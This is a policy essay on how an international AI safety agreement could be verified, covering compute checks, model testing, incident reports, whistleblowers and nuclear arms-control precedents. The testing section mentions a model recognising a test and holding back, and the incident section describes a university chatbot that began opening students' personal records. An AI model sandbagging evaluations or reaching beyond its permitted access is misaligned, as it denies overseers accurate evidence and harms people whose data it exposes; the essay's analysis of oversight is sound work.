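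Inspectors could start with the simpler task of checking whether the chips are training anything at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let the inspecting body limit how fast data moves between chips, so that inspectors can tell permitted use of existing models from forbidden training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this approach alone. That approach could support a complete pause in training, but an agreement that allowed some training would need the harder checks.

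A pause could in principle be checked now, but it would be very disruptive. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. New tools for verifying workloads would let the data centres turn back on. That seems right, since it is much easier to confirm that a giant data centre is using no power than to learn what a busy one is doing. But few governments would switch off the chips that run their banks' and hospitals' AI systems just to stop a rival from training a new model.

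### Testing the models

Governments have practised independent testing, through their safety institutes, more than any other proposed check on frontier models. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but a good result is weaker evidence that it is safe. The testers may have given the model too few tools or too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. The UN board adds that researchers cannot yet verify a system's inner workings reliably enough to satisfy another party.

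A company could also submit a cautious version of a model for testing and run a different one. Participants at the May workshop thought current methods could prove which version is running. Developers want this proof too, because it would help them notice if an insider had tampered with a model. But the security features in today's chips are usually impractical for running the largest models, so proof may be hardest to get for the models where it matters most.

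Outside evaluators also often have few resources and see little of how a developer built its model, according to FAR.AI's summary. Governments could change this by law without waiting for new technology.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports show how systems fail outside a planned test, but they omit whatever a company did not notice, did not write down or chose to hide. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August 2026), an AI auditor describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but made no official record, because no rule required one.

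August wants fixed legal deadlines for reports and audits that cover companies' test environments, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders heard about the July incident. She writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. A small UN office could not read that many reports, so it would need national regulators to sort them first by agreed categories of severity.

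California offers one model for those regulators. Under its frontier AI law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies can check the claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). An international body could begin by collecting what such regulators learn. It would miss what they miss, but it could notice when the same fault appears in several countries.

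Whistleblowers could reveal things that inspectors would not know to ask about, including a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Hundreds of engineers might know about a large training run, which would make it harder to hide. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Some of them might report a violation, but reporting a chief executive is much riskier than signing a letter that chief executives have also signed.

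Whistleblowers would need protection from governments as well as employers. Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, told a British newspaper about his country's weapons programme in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A UN body could give a Chinese or American engineer a confidential channel, but it could do little to protect the engineer's family.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

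Nuclear inspectors mainly do accounting. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so its inspectors measure the material, seal it, and return to check whether any is missing. This method would not detect the theft of an AI model, because a thief could copy the model and leave the original in place. Even the largest models take up only a few terabytes, which fit on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket. AI inspectors therefore have to catch dangerous training before it produces a model, or watch for the large numbers of chips needed to run many copies of it.

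The comparison works better for the buildings, because uranium enrichment plants and frontier data centres are both expensive, specialised and hard to move. A data centre may even be easier to find, because it uses so much power.

Arms control also shows that negotiators often limit what they can monitor instead of what worries them most. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) begins with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept three. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal. In 1972 they limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. Belfield notes that verification had to rely on satellites and other remote methods because the Soviet Union objected to on-site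 inspections.

For AI, the equivalent would be a limit on the size of data centres or the number of chips in one place. It would be crude, because it would also restrict chips used to forecast the weather and would miss a dangerous model that needed few chips. But two governments that distrust each other could check much of each other's compliance themselves.

A useful agreement doesn't need perfect verification either. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) argues from the nuclear experience that negotiators should avoid worst-case thinking. They could ask instead whether a cheat could gain anything important before others noticed and responded. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips, 5,000 hidden ones are tolerable. If the requirement later falls to 5,000, they no longer are, so an agreement that was safe to sign in 2027 might not be safe to keep in 2030.

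### What happens when great powers stay out

The International Criminal Court can prosecute crimes committed on its members' territory even if the suspect's country never joined. It issued an arrest warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in March 2023, and he stayed away from a summit that August in South Africa, which is a member. A year later he visited Mongolia, also a member, which did not arrest him. So the court has not been useless without the great powers, but it depends on its members to make arrests, and they may not want to offend those powers.

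The nuclear ban treaty has been even weaker. Most of its members already accepted IAEA inspections, so it added almost nothing new to inspect. An AI treaty among countries without frontier developers would also give inspectors little to inspect at first.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the encouraging case, because its members could put pressure on outsiders. From 1990 they had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members, and they later extended the ban to products containing them, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported such products, joined in 1992, partly because of the ban. China and India held out until richer countries agreed to help pay for substitutes.

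Those trade measures worked because the United States and most other big producers had already joined the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing access to the larger market. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, members that restricted trade with them would lose access to nearly all the best models. The precedent therefore supports using trade pressure on the last few countries to join, but not on the United States and China.

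### What leverage the September signatories have

The signatories of the September call have some things that AI companies want, of which the most useful is probably access to the European market. Since August 2026 the European Commission, whose president signed the call, has been able to demand information about general-purpose models on sale in the EU, evaluate them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. This gives evaluators a legal right to examine American and Chinese models even if neither government joins a safety body. Like other market rules, these powers do much less about unreleased models.

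Other countries also depend on the United States for AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the US government briefly suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026, which confirmed European worries about relying on American AI. A hospital that uses such a model to find software flaws would lose that protection if Washington cut off access during a dispute about inspections.

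The Netherlands, another signatory, could threaten to ban sales of chipmaking machines, but the threat is probably too destructive to be credible in a dispute about test results. It looks like the strongest threat available because the Dutch company ASML, which relies on mirrors from Germany, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. But a ban would hurt Taiwan and South Korea first, and would take years to reduce the supply of computing power, because existing machines and chips would keep working. The United States also supplies vital parts of the machines and could retaliate. China already cannot buy the most advanced ones, so the Dutch have little left to threaten it with.

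Hosting data centres gives governments a more practical kind of power. The United Arab Emirates is hosting one of the largest AI projects outside the United States, and the Nordic countries and Canada have the cheap electricity and cool climate that companies want. A host country can make inspection a condition of the building permit, and several hosts could use the same team of inspectors. Companies could still keep their most sensitive work at home. Washington has a reason to prefer this, since Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres. Washington could also forbid foreign inspections in its chip export licences.

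Middle powers could also try to become less dependent. AMC Insights proposes that they pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. This would give them bargaining power and a laboratory they could open to inspectors, but it would also add another competitor to the race they want to slow down.

### What a body could do without them

Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's Scientific Panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and their home governments can slow the AI race. A safety body could still do several useful jobs without that power.

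| Function | If the United States and China both stay out |
|---|---|
| Shared tests | Works for models on sale and open-weight models, but not for secret or unreleased ones |
| Warnings | Works between members, though often only after an incident has begun |
| Incident records | Covers attacks on members' own networks and whatever companies volunteer |
| Inspection | Works only at data centres on members' territory |
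| Limits on training | Fails worldwide, because the leading developers can carry on at home |

Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested to Stokel-Walker that incident monitoring would suit the UN, because it would save every country from building its own system. Companies might volunteer some of the information. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that several of the largest companies joined governments at a meeting in Paris on 9 November in pledging to share warnings about serious incidents. If a power company in Kenya found a strange agent in its network, a shared record might tell it within hours that a bank in Singapore had seen the same one, and neither would need permission from Washington or Beijing to share what it knew.

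Members could also develop verification methods for others to use later. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes this role for Australia. Norway, which has no nuclear warheads, has done something similar. From 2007 it worked with Britain on how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a warhead without learning how the warhead worked. The exercise produced methods that nuclear-armed states could adopt, though it did not lead any of them to disarm.

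A safety body could check much more if just one of the two leaders joined. If only the United States joined, inspectors could in principle reach about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters. But Congress would ask why American companies should accept limits that Chinese companies did not, so limits on training would probably not last long. Tests, security rules and incident reports would be more likely to last, because they are useful to a country even if its rival does nothing. If only China joined, the body would learn a lot about the second-largest developer but still know little about the largest.

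### What would settle the argument

Sceptics can argue that a body without the United States and China would do harm by offering false comfort. It would publish reassuring reports on the models it could examine while having no access to the dangerous ones. Ministers might then put off the harder negotiations with Washington and Beijing. Even if both countries joined, the body would have to rely on unproven tools to check AI training, and a government that trusted those tools too early could fall behind one that cheated.

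Supporters can answer that there will be no working tools in a crisis unless somebody starts building them beforehand. Panda makes this point about technical preparation in general, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If so, a large part of what is missing may be a reliable way to check it. American and Chinese researchers have at least begun to discuss one together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) compare approaches based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, and say that they vary in maturity.

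The supporters have the better case on tests, warnings and incident records, which do not depend on unproven technology. The sceptics are right about inspection and limits for now, and a trial could show whether that will change. In the trial, one team would run a cluster of several thousand chips and try to hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work. Inspectors would have to find it with only the agreed tools, and a third team would try to steal the company's secrets through those tools. The teams would repeat this many times, sometimes with nothing hidden, and publish how many violations the inspectors missed and how many false alarms they raised.

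In an AI trial, American and Chinese engineers should take turns hiding training runs and trying to detect them. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later both countries ratified a treaty limiting underground tests that they had signed in 1974. If inspectors in the AI trial missed most of the hidden runs, governments should not sign training limits that depend on the inspectors' tools. If they caught nearly all of the runs and no secrets leaked, neither government could still claim that checking is impossible, and one that refused it would have to admit that it did not want it.

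The first serious dispute over access would test middle powers' leverage in a way that a trial would not. For example, the European Commission might demand to examine a new American model, and the company might threaten, with the White House's support, to withdraw it from Europe. If the company gave way, other governments could reasonably try the same thing. But if the Commission backed down, a safety body without the United States could examine only what companies chose to show it.
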